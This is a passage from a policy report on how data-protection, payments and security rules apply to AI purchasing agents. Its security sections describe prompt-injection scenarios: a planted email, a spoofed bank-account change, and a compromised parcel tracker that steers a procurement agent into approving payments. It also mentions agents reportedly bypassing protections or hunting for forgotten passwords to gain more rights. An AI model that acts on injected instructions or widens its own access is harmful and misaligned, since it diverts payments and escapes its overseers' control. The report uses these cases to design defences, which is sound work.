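A company might try to avoid Article 22 by separating the assessment from the decision. The CJEU addressed this in its first ruling on the article, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a bank had refused a woman a loan because of a score that SCHUFA supplied. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision.

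The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons, when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The Court was worried that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the duties now fall on the agency as well as the lender. The Court left the German court to decide whether a national exemption could still permit the scoring.

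Suppose the purchasing agent asks an outside service for a reliability score on each self-employed supplier and stops buying from anyone below 50. Under SCHUFA, the service may be making Article 22 decisions even though it never places or cancels an order. Whether it is depends on how its customers use the score, which the service can't see. A sensible scoring service would ask them and limit that use in its contract.

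If both agents belong to the purchasing company, splitting the work between them changes little, as under the AI Act, because the same company is responsible for the score and the cancelled order. Putting a manager between the agents may not help either, because the score could still count as the decision if the manager follows it in 99 cases out of 100 without looking at anything else.

The ruling sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". How often a manager departs from the score is useful evidence. But a high rate of agreement isn't conclusive, because a manager should follow an accurate score most of the time, so what the manager looked at before agreeing is better evidence.

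### What the person can ask to know

It is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The CJEU's next important ruling, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), concerned a mobile phone operator that refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

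The company has to explain the procedure and the principles it actually applied to the person's data, and if it claims that trade secrets prevent this, a court or authority can examine the material in private, according to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Handing over the algorithm would not explain the decision to most people. The judgment suggests that one useful explanation would be to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data.

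This is harder with an agent than with a scoring formula. A language model asked for a reason afterwards can write a plausible one that did not affect the outcome. The company can rerun the case with one fact changed, but the AEPD warns that the same input can lead an agent through different sequences of actions over time, so a single rerun proves little. The company would need to run the case, say, twenty times with the late deliveries and twenty times without them. For those runs, it would need to have kept the memory and settings the agent had when it made the decision.

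### The UK, California and a proposed change in the EU

The UK has moved away from the EU's general prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which let companies make most significant decisions by software alone if the required safeguards are in place, but keep a stricter rule for sensitive data. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count.

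California's privacy regulations are more precise about what the human must do. They apply to companies above certain size or data thresholds and cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, healthcare and work. Companies already using the technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

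| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software decide alone? | Only under an exception | Usually, with safeguards | Yes, with notice and other duties |
| What takes a decision outside the rules? | A human genuinely takes part | Meaningful human involvement | A human who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision |
| What can the person do? | Obtain human intervention, give their view, contest | Be informed, give their view, obtain human intervention, contest | Get an explanation and often opt out, for example unless the business offers a human appeal |

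An agent that screens applicants without human involvement could therefore be lawful in London but unlawful in Madrid. A company working in California, the EU and the UK could use California's description of the reviewer as a practical minimum, since a reviewer who lacked any of the abilities it lists would probably not satisfy the EU or UK test.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of permitted cases. Under the proposal, a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would weaken the objection to the company's automated sift of 400 applications. The Digital Omnibus on AI, from the same package, did not change Article 22. A company should therefore not rely on the wider wording unless the GDPR text in force contains it.

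### Who is the controller?

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The AEPD treats an agent as a means the controller has chosen, so the purchasing company remains the controller when its agent picks the steps, just as it was when a clerk picked them.

An agent may involve many more outside parties than the clerk did, and their roles differ. By the AEPD's reasoning, a website that gives the agent an exchange rate but learns nothing about any person has no role under data protection law. A language model service that receives the joiner's emails to draft replies is a processor. If that service also wants to train its models on the emails, it has its own purpose, and the company must check whether this is lawful before the agent sends anything. The AEPD wants the controller to document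 these flows and each party's role. It also warns that an agent could create unintended relationships by giving consent or entering into a contract on a user's behalf.

### What the agent may remember

GDPR limits on purpose and storage apply to an agent's memory as they do to any other file. The AEPD distinguishes working memory, which the agent uses to do its tasks, from logs, which people use to check on the agent. Both may contain personal data, and the company must be able to find, correct and delete it when someone exercises their rights.

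The AEPD mainly recommends separating working memory by purpose and, where necessary, by case and user. A note about the joiner's late delivery may help the agent chase a parcel, but the agent should not draw on it months later when choosing a freelancer to fit out an office. The AEPD also separates a user's preferences from the organisation's policies. If one buyer tells the agent that she prefers large suppliers, the agent may use that preference when presenting her results, but should not treat it as the company's policy towards sole traders.

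An agent can also store its own conclusion, read it back later as a fact, and draw a stronger conclusion from it. The AEPD describes such feedback loops and recommends expiry dates for stored notes, checks for inconsistent entries, and a way to switch off persistent memory for risky subtasks.

Logs are harder to limit because the company needs them to explain decisions, yet a complete log of everyone's messages can amount to surveillance. The AEPD proposes keeping the content in a separate log for each purpose, with its own access rules and expiry date. A component that serves several purposes, such as the language model, would record only where a request came from and what type it was. The company could then reconstruct the joiner's case without leaving her correspondence in a shared log.

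### Three abilities that should not meet unsupervised

The AEPD also adopts a security rule of thumb called the Rule of 2, which began as a rule for web browsers and which Meta, among others, adapted for agents. An agent should not do all three of the following without human supervision:

1. process input that nobody has verified
2. access sensitive information or systems
3. take actions automatically

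The AEPD's example is an agent that answers email. It reads messages from strangers, can open the user's private files, and sends replies by itself. A stranger could hide instructions in a message, and the agent might reply with the files.

The purchasing agent has the same combination if it reads suppliers' emails, holds their bank details and makes payments. An email that appears to come from the joiner could give it a new account number. The company can remove one of the three abilities, for instance by making a person confirm every change of bank details. It could also have a separate agent without access to payments read the emails, provided the purchasing agent doesn't simply accept whatever that agent passes on.

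The AEPD stresses that the rule is a minimum for security. The rule does not cover whether a decision about someone is accurate or fair. An agent that reads only the company's own verified delivery records satisfies the rule but can still wrongly drop a supplier.

### The British regulator's open question

On 8 October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests and deployments in which agents reportedly bypassed protections or reached outside systems. In November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) applied the same principle to online advertising, stating that agents create no new set of data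 protection requirements there and that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility to an agent.

The ICO is less certain about how companies should comply in practice. On the day of its October statement, it opened a call for evidence that ran until 20 November. The 37-page document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In one of its 30 requests, the ICO asks how logging supports compliant decisions that take several stages (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). This is a good question because Article 22 and its UK successor both start from "a decision", and an agent may never take a step that anyone would recognise as one.

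### How a joiner drops off the supplier list

Suppose a self-employed joiner sells the company €1,200 of shelving a month, 30% of her income. Her case then goes through five steps:

1. In January, a delivery company's data show two of her deliveries as a day late. The company's warehouse was closed on both days, but the data do not include this.
2. The agent stores a note that her deliveries are unreliable.
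3. In February, it uses the note to rank her sixth among shelving suppliers.
4. It asks only the top five for quotes, so she gets no more requests.
5. In August, it proposes archiving 40 suppliers with no orders for six months. A clerk approves the list, which includes her.

Each step looks like ordinary administration. Even if each were right 98% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right only about 90% of the time. The AEPD calls this compounding error and gives a similar example of an agent that treats incomplete data as complete and bases further actions on it.

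The GDPR applies because a sole trader is a natural person. Article 22 would not protect a limited company. The effect on the joiner is probably significant, since she has lost almost a third of her income. A supplier who lost 2% of their income would have a much weaker case.

The company could argue that it never made a decision and that no customer has to keep ordering. This is reasonable as contract law, but SCHUFA makes it risky under Article 22. The National Law Review's *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values* (2023) reads that ruling as covering a score that in fact rules a person out, even if it does not lead automatically to a legal decision. The joiner's ranking did this in February, so a court could well treat the ranking as the decision and the missing requests for quotes as its effect.

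The clerk's approval in August does not change that. By then she had lost six months of orders, and the reason on the clerk's screen, "no orders for six months", resulted from the agent's own ranking. A careful clerk could check that the statement was true and still approve the wrong outcome.

The law is less clear if the joiner slips from first to fourth place and her orders dwindle over a year. There is no cut-off and no date on which anything happened to her. SCHUFA is of limited help because it concerned one identifiable score and one refused loan. The GDPR's general duties of accuracy and fairness still apply, but they do not give her a right to have a human look at her case.

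The company can close much of this gap by monitoring outcomes as well as steps. For example, its software could alert a buyer whenever a sole trader's requests for quotes fall by half over two months, whatever the cause. With 60 sole traders, there might be four alerts a month. At fifteen minutes each, they would take the buyer an hour a month. The buyer should see the delivery records, not just the agent's note, and be able to put the joiner back on the list. So that the joiner doesn't lose work in the meantime, the agent should keep asking her for quotes until the buyer has decided.

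In the UK the company could instead let the agent decide and offer a review afterwards, but it would have to tell the joiner about the decision. A useful message would tell her that two January deliveries recorded as late had lowered her ranking, that she would get no more requests for quotes, and how to reach someone who could change this. She could then reply that the warehouse had been closed.

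## Payments and trading: consent to each transaction or limits set in advance

When the purchasing agent pays a supplier, it also comes under payments law. In Europe, that law requires a person to confirm the specific amount and payee for most online payments. In securities trading, software can send thousands of orders a second, so regulators accepted long ago that nobody can review each one, and they require automatic limits instead. A company that wants an agent to spend money will probably need some combination of confirmation by a person and automatic limits.

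### One confirmation for one payment

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires banks and other payment providers to apply strong customer authentication (SCA) when a payer initiates an electronic payment. The UK has kept the requirement. According to Pinsent Masons, SCA should ensure that payers are who they say they are and consent to the payment. The bank checks at least two of three elements: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The elements must be independent, so that a thief who obtains one does not obtain another with it.

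Remote payments also need dynamic linking. The payer sees the amount and the payee, and confirming them produces a code that must be specific to both, according to the legal publisher Chambers. If someone changes €900 to €9,000 or swaps the payee, the code stops working.

According to the law firm Ashurst, SCA applies when an agent initiates a payment for the payer or sets up a mandate for a merchant to collect payments later. The purchasing agent can therefore prepare a payment, but a person normally has to confirm it. If the company paid for every order separately, that could mean 75 confirmations a day. The technical rules under PSD2 allow a payer to confirm a batch of payments with one code tied to the total and to the listed payees. The manager who approves 15 large payments before going home can therefore confirm them all with a single fingerprint, even without reading the list.

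Under PSD2, the EU's payments directive, a payer can consent in advance to a series of payments and agree spending limits with the bank. Dynamic linking is a harder obstacle because it requires an authentication code tied to the payee, and the code cannot be tied to a supplier the agent has not yet chosen.

### Payments that can skip the confirmation

The technical rules contain several exemptions. These matter most for an agent:

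| Exemption | Main condition | Possible use by the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | Up to €30, with a fresh SCA after €100 in total or five payments | Very small orders |
| Trusted payee | The payer has put the payee on a list at the bank, using SCA | Regular suppliers |
| Recurring payment | Same amount and same payee each time, with SCA at the start | Subscriptions |
| Risk analysis | The provider judges the payment low-risk and has a low fraud rate; up to €500 at most | Many small orders, if the provider agrees |
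| Corporate process | A dedicated channel for businesses that the supervisor considers equally secure | Supplier invoices of any size |

The payer cannot simply claim an exemption, and Payment Expert (2025) notes that it is not always obvious who is responsible for applying it. The limit on the low-value exemption is too low for much of what people ask agents to buy. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that purchases through Meta's Muse agent averaged over $200.

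For the purchasing company, the corporate exemption is the most useful. Large firms were already paying suppliers in bulk from their accounting software when the EU wrote these rules. If the company's bank offers a channel for such payments, the agent could use it without a person confirming each one. The channel protects against outsiders who try to send false payment orders. It does not check whether the agent chose the right supplier or paid the same invoice twice, so the company has to check that itself.

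### When the agent holds the credentials

A user can get around the confirmation by giving the agent a password and access to the phone or mailbox that receives one-time codes. The bank then receives two correct elements, but a single break-in to the agent would expose both. A successful check also no longer shows that any person knows about the payment.

This can also cost the user money. PSD2 requires customers to take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and it normally limits their share of an unauthorised payment to €50 unless they were grossly negligent. A bank could well argue that handing both elements to software was gross negligence. Licensed payment initiation services are safer because they are allowed to start a payment from a customer's account while the customer still authenticates with the bank.

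In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It caps the loss from an unauthorised transfer at $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the loss, and generally at $500 after that. Losses can be unlimited if the consumer does not report a transfer shown on a statement within 60 days. A transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or code to the person who made it. The official commentary says the consumer is fully liable even when that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended.

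Suppose a woman gives a shopping agent her debit card details to buy up to $100 of groceries, and it buys a $700 television. On this reading, she is liable for the whole $700. If a thief had bought the television with her stolen card and she had reported the theft the next day, she would have been liable for at most $50.

The rule refers to a "person" who received the card, so it does not fit a software agent exactly. A bank could treat the company that runs the agent as that person, or treat the agent as the customer's own tool, so that she made the transfer herself. Either reading makes it hard for her to call the purchase unauthorised. She has a better argument if a criminal hides instructions on a web page that trick the agent into paying the criminal. Regulation E protects consumers when a criminal obtains their card or code by fraud, but here the criminal obtains neither, and the text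 does not settle the case.

The invented company has less protection than she does. Regulation E covers only accounts that people use for personal, family or household purposes, and PSD2 lets banks and business customers agree not to apply some of its liability rules. Before it connects the agent, the company should therefore agree with its bank on what happens after a wrong payment.

### Signed spending mandates

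Several technology companies are trying to let users consent before an agent has found anything to buy. The user signs a spending mandate, a digital record of what the agent may do, and the agent shows it to the merchant and the payment provider. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists several protocols that support agent purchases, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

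In the version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025, a user who is present signs the contents and price of the final basket, much as in an ordinary checkout. A user who will be absent instead signs an "intent mandate", which sets conditions such as the type of goods, a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent can then put together a basket that meets those conditions. The card network and the bank also receive a record that an agent took part.

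The signature proves that somebody with the user's key approved those exact conditions and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the agent understood them. If the mandate is for "a quiet printer under €300", a merchant's software can reject one at €320, but a very loud one at €290 passes. Software can enforce a mandate's amounts, dates and named merchants much more reliably than its descriptions.

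Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) recommends combining mandates with limits on amounts and frequency, lists of permitted payees, and "step-up" conditions under which a person must authenticate again. The law firm also wants a full record of who consented, what the mandate covered and what the agent did, because it expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the particular payee, amount and timing.

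PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do. Mastercard says that all its European card issuers are enabled for its Agent Pay system at network level, and that banks have completed live agent purchases. These purchases used passkeys, which are login keys typically unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. They were made under controlled conditions on Mastercard's own platform, so they show that the technology can work but provide little evidence about an agent that shops while its user is asleep.

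### Whether regulators accept a mandate

A signed mandate does not currently replace SCA in the EU. Osborne Clarke found no special regime for agent payments, so the ordinary rules apply. *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, by the consultancy Reply, suggests working around this by treating the purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction with consent specific to the agent. The merchant triggers such payments under an earlier agreement, as with a monthly gym fee, and they do not need a fresh SCA each time.

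In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) argues that an agent's purchase will not count as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation. The Council adopted its position on the text on 29 October 2026, but the regulation is not yet law. If a customer tells an agent "buy me this", the customer has triggered the payment, not the merchant. The customer must also give the mandate to the merchant, but a customer using an agent typically gives it to the agent. Card messages can carry a label for an agent's purchase, but the label records only what the sender says the payment is.

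Berryman's reading is a payments practitioner's, not a court's, but the wording he cites supports it. That wording lifts SCA only where the payment happens "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". The remaining option is a standing mandate to the merchant itself, which requires SCA if the payer sets it up remotely and a payment provider is involved. The purchasing company could give such a mandate to a paper wholesaler it has bought from for ten years, but not to a supplier the agent has just found.

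UK regulators are more openly considering new rules. An official quoted by Pinsent Masons thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person approve everything an agent does. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in March that it would consider whether regulation needs to change for agent payments, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). By October it was planning a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

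For now, the FCA leaves firms much of the decision about whether to accept payments instructed by an agent. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA asked firms in its November guidance to consider whether to accept such payments at all, and what liabilities this could create. Freshfields (2026) adds that payment providers must work out how to verify an agent and whether they can ensure its payments match the payer's instructions. Two banks could reasonably reach different answers, so a company needs to ask its own bank. A mandate is still worth having as evidence of what the user agreed to, though Ashurst considers it unclear who is liable if the agent exceeds it.

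### How trading firms limit orders they never see

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires broker-dealers, the firms that send orders to an exchange for themselves or their customers, to have automatic controls that can block an order before it reaches the market. The EU has similar requirements in RTS 6, a technical standard under its securities markets directive, MiFID II.

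| Safeguard | Rule 15c3-5 (US) | RTS 6 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each order | Reject orders beyond set prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates | Price bands, maximum order value and volume |
| Limit on the total | Credit and capital thresholds set in advance | Market and credit risk limits, maximum number of messages |
| Stop function | No separate requirement, but the thresholds must block further orders | Ability to cancel any or all open orders at once |
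| Testing | Review of the controls at least once a year | Tests before deployment, annual self-assessment and stress tests |
| Responsible people | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | Designated staff authorise deployment and any exception for a blocked order |

Neither set of rules requires a person to approve an ordinary order. People set the limits, test the system and deal with exceptions. RTS 6 also requires staff to monitor trading as it happens, with alerts no more than five seconds after a relevant event.

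One RTS 6 control would suit many agents. A firm must count how often a trading strategy has run, and after a set number of repetitions the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. This control works even if nobody has noticed a problem. A purchasing agent could likewise stop after placing the same order five times.

Rule 15c3-5 also generally requires the broker-dealer to keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer who wants to trade faster cannot relax them. By the same reasoning, an agent should not be able to change its own spending limit.

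### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The first case under the market access rule shows what can happen when software acts faster than its supervisors. The US broker-dealer Knight Capital used an automated router to send share orders to the market. The SEC (2013) gives this sequence:

- In 2005 Knight moved a section of the router's code, which made one of its functions defective. Knight no longer meant to use the function but left it in the router.
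- In late July 2012 Knight installed new code in the router incorrectly.
- On 1 August, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Nobody acted on them that day.
- When trading began, some orders set off the defective function, which could not recognise when the router had already filled an order. In 45 minutes, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212.

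That is about 1,500 orders a second. Knight bought and sold 397 million shares. The SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, says that by the time Knight stopped, it held an unwanted net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million a minute. In October 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

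Knight Capital had staff present the whole time. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that staff generally did not read the 97 emails when they arrived because nobody had designed them as alerts. Once trading started, the technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

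The most important missing control was an automatic link between Knight's risk monitor and its order entry. Knight had set capital thresholds for the firm, but crossing them did not stop new orders. It also did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Even a crude check would have caught a ratio of almost 19,000 to one within seconds.

The market access rule already existed in 2012, but Knight had not connected its limits to anything that could stop an order, so the failure is not evidence that preset limits are too weak. The SEC also criticised Knight's annual review, which mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The review paid too little attention to what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A company that assesses an agent with a checklist of its safeguards could easily make the same mistake.

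Knight's router was ordinary software with a fault. An agent may also try another method when a control blocks it, which the router could not do.

### What US bank supervisors now expect

On 17 April 2026, three US federal agencies replaced long-standing guidance for banks on managing the risk of models, such as a formula that estimates whether a borrower will repay. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

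The guidance can therefore cover a bank's credit-scoring model but not an agent that acts on the scores. The agent is still subject to supervision. According to a footnote, banks' own risk management and governance practices should determine the right controls, and Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the general expectations for banks still apply. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, announced in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

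In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework that does cover agents, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, not to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

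According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may have a person either approve actions in advance or actively monitor them, depending on factors such as reversibility and the volume of actions. Monitoring counts as human-on-the-loop only if the person has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Knight's technology staff would probably have failed that test, since the router kept sending orders while they looked for the fault.

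The framework creates no requirements for banks, so it is a guide to what an examiner may ask. State examiners, whose agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, have a guide too. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September.

### A daily cap for the purchasing agent

The invented company can use the trading model for its small orders. The agent places 60 a day, each capped at €1,000, so it could commit the company to €60,000 in a day before anyone reviews the orders. A daily cap of €20,000 cuts that maximum to a third and adds no approvals on days when spending stays below the cap. Once the agent reaches the cap, further orders wait until the manager releases them.

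The right cap depends on normal spending. If small orders average €250, an ordinary day's 60 orders total €15,000, and the agent will rarely reach the cap. If they average €600, the agent will have to stop after 33 orders, and the manager will soon be approving the rest out of habit.

The company's exposure also depends on how quickly somebody notices a fault. If the manager reads the logs only on Fridays, five days of wrong orders could cost €100,000 with the daily cap and €300,000 without it. Checking the totals every day would reduce the risk more than halving the cap would.

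The €20,000 cap does not stop an agent from splitting an €8,000 purchase into eight orders, because the total is still well below the cap. To prevent this, the company needs a daily spending limit for each supplier, similar to the market access rule's checks on order size and duplicates. If orders to one supplier pass €1,000 in a day, the next one goes to the manager. An agent could still spread the purchase over several suppliers, so a limit for each type of goods would also help.

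Limits work well here because every order has a price, which emails and file deletions lack. The company could allow 50 emails an hour or 20 deletions a day, but the damage hardly depends on the number. One email can send the company's price list to a competitor, and one deletion can destroy the only copy of a contract. Restricting which files the agent can open and whom it can email would prevent more harm, as would keeping deleted files for 30 days.

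Exchanges also provide a current market price, which software can use to detect an absurd order. The last invoice works almost as well for printer paper, but a designer's fee may have no comparable figure.

A spending limit also protects only the party whose money is at stake. Most of the damage from Knight's mistake showed up in its own accounts. When the purchasing agent stops asking the self-employed joiner for quotes, she loses almost a third of her income, but a spending cap would not detect this because the company spends nothing.

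Finally, the limit has to cover every way the agent can spend money. A trading algorithm can usually do little except send orders through the firm's systems, but the purchasing agent has a browser. If that browser has stored a company credit card, the agent can buy from a web shop, bypassing the purchasing software and its €20,000 cap. The company should remove the card or ask the bank to put a limit on it too.

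## Identity, permissions and two-person approval in security standards

A spending limit protects the company only if the agent cannot raise it or pay another way. Whether the agent can do either depends on its accounts and permissions, which security standards cover.

The most detailed of these standards is SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies must apply it, and many companies use it by choice. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and auditors certify companies against it. Businesses that handle payment card data must follow PCI DSS under their contracts with banks and card networks. A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion, based on criteria from the American accountancy profession, on how a service company protects its customers' data.

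| Safeguard | SP 800-53 | ISO 27001, Annex A | PCI DSS | SOC 2 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | IA-2 for users, IA-9 for services and applications | 5.16 | 8.2 for people, 8.6 for system accounts | CC6.1, CC6.2 |
| Separation of duties | AC-5 | 5.3 | Mainly between test and live systems (6.5.4) | CC6.3, as a factor to consider |
| Least privilege | AC-6 | 5.15, 5.18, 8.2 | 7.2, including system accounts | CC6.3, as a factor to consider |
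| Dual authorisation | AC-3(2) | No separate control | Only where staff handle unencrypted keys by hand (3.7.6) | No separate criterion |
| Non-repudiation | AU-10 | No separate control | No separate requirement, but logs must identify the user | No separate criterion |

SP 800-53 also groups its controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Non-repudiation is only in the high baseline, and dual authorisation is in none of them, so an organisation that follows a baseline and adds no other controls may have neither.

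Several SP 800-53 controls cover both users and processes that act on behalf of users. An agent is such a process, so the wording fits it. But each of these controls also relies on something about people that may not be true of an agent.

### What each control takes for granted

*Unique identification* (IA-2) gives each user a separate identity and links it to any software that runs for that user, so an investigator can trace an action to a person. This assumes that software running under the login of Maria, a buyer, does roughly what she told it to do. An agent can also have its own identity, and IA-9 already requires one for services and applications before they communicate with other systems. The trace breaks if the agent uses Maria's login or if three helper agents share one account. If people can log in to a system account, PCI DSS requires the business to be able to attribute every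 action there to an individual. The guidance that accompanies ISO 27001 calls for separate approval and independent oversight of non-human identities, which suits an agent well.

*Separation of duties* (AC-5) splits a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. If one employee adds suppliers and another pays them, a thief must recruit the other employee, who may report them. Software can enforce this split on agents by refusing payments from any account that can create suppliers. But the split gives little protection if one agent controls both accounts, since it needs no accomplice. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that runs on a reused service account (an account intended for software). The agent raises orders and also changes suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", which the finance system approves automatically.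 An auditor would normally object to a clerk with both permissions, but may scrutinize a service account less.

*Least privilege* (AC-6) allows each user or process only the access its task needs, so somebody must be able to specify that access beforehand. For a clerk, a job description is usually enough. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), treats this as an open question for agents, because a company may not be able to predict what actions an agent will need when it deploys one. The control still works, since a system that blocks file deletion can block it for an agent as well as for a clerk. Companies are more likely to go wrong when they set the permissions, because broad access saves them from interruptions.

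Excess access is also more dangerous with an agent than with an employee. Most employees never open half the folders they have access to. According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, an agent may try several paths to its goal, exploit a vulnerability, or find a forgotten password that gives it more rights. Permissions that are each correct can still be too broad in combination. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, observes that harm can arise from several actions that are each authorised. For example, the purchasing agent is allowed to read a supplier's confidential price list and to email other suppliers. If it quotes those prices to a competing supplier to get a discount, it has stayed within both permissions.

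*Dual authorisation* (AC-3(2)), or two-person control, blocks selected actions until two authorised individuals approve them. It depends on the two people judging separately, and NIST suggests rotating them to make collusion harder. The control still works if the purchasing agent prepares a payment and two people release it. It fails if one of them has given the agent their login, because the system then counts two approvals when only one person has reviewed the payment. An agent's own approval doesn't satisfy the control either, because an agent is not an "individual" in the standard's sense.

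*Non-repudiation* (AU-10) calls for evidence strong enough that a person cannot later deny an action. A digital signature can still prove that the purchasing agent's key signed an order, but not that anyone at the company wanted it. Booth and colleagues ask how to bind an agent's actions to a human authorisation. Until a company has solved that, the evidence leads to a piece of software. If the agent signs with Maria's key, the evidence is worse than having none, because it points to someone who may know nothing about the order.

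### The confused deputy

An outsider can still misuse an agent that has its own correct identity and valid permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that has its own authority and acts on requests from others, and it is "confused" because it does not distinguish its own authority from the requester's. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write in the folder where the company kept its billing file. A user who had no access to the billing file named it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

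The guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies gives a version with a procurement agent. The agencies belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The scenario runs as follows:

1. An organisation has an agent manage procurement approvals and talk to vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start.
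2. Other agents begin to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions without checking them.
3. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses.
4. Through that tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent modifies contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not do, and no alert goes off.
5. The audit log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work, so the organisation notices late.

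No safeguard fails in the last two steps. The agent's identity is genuine, it has permission to approve payments, and the log is accurate, but none of these safeguards verifies where the request came from. The attacker also entered through the weakest point, a parcel tracker, which few companies would examine as carefully as their payment software. The tracker can still gain the same power as that software if the agent acts on the data it receives from the tracker.

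Suppose the purchasing agent uses such a tracker, and a delivery report from it includes a notice that a supplier has a new bank account and that an invoice for €9,400 is overdue. A clerk would wonder why bank account information is in a delivery report. The agent may update the account and pay the invoice without questioning the notice.

The remedy is to check the authority of whoever made the request as well as the agent's own. The tracker is not authorized to change bank details, so a request that starts there should fail even if the agent is authorized to make the change. This check is simple when the request has a clear origin, such as a logged-in employee. It is harder when an agent acts after reading forty documents, because a language model takes them all in as text and nothing marks which sentence led to the payment. The areas Booth and colleagues list for NIST's project include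 recording where prompts and data came from, so that software can consider the source before it allows an action.

### Why a check at start-up is not enough

In the procurement scenario, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at deployment. Many systems have a similar weakness on a smaller scale, since they check permissions when a program starts and then reuse the result. This is often good enough for a conventional program, whose steps are fixed.

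An agent's course of action can change after the system checks its permissions. Suppose the purchasing agent starts at 8:00, and the system confirms that it may read supplier emails and pay invoices. At 10:00 the agent connects to a new supplier's ordering site. At 10:05 it reads a message from that site, and at 10:06 it pays an invoice mentioned in the message. The payment relies on the 8:00 check, which the system made before the agent had connected to the supplier or read the message.

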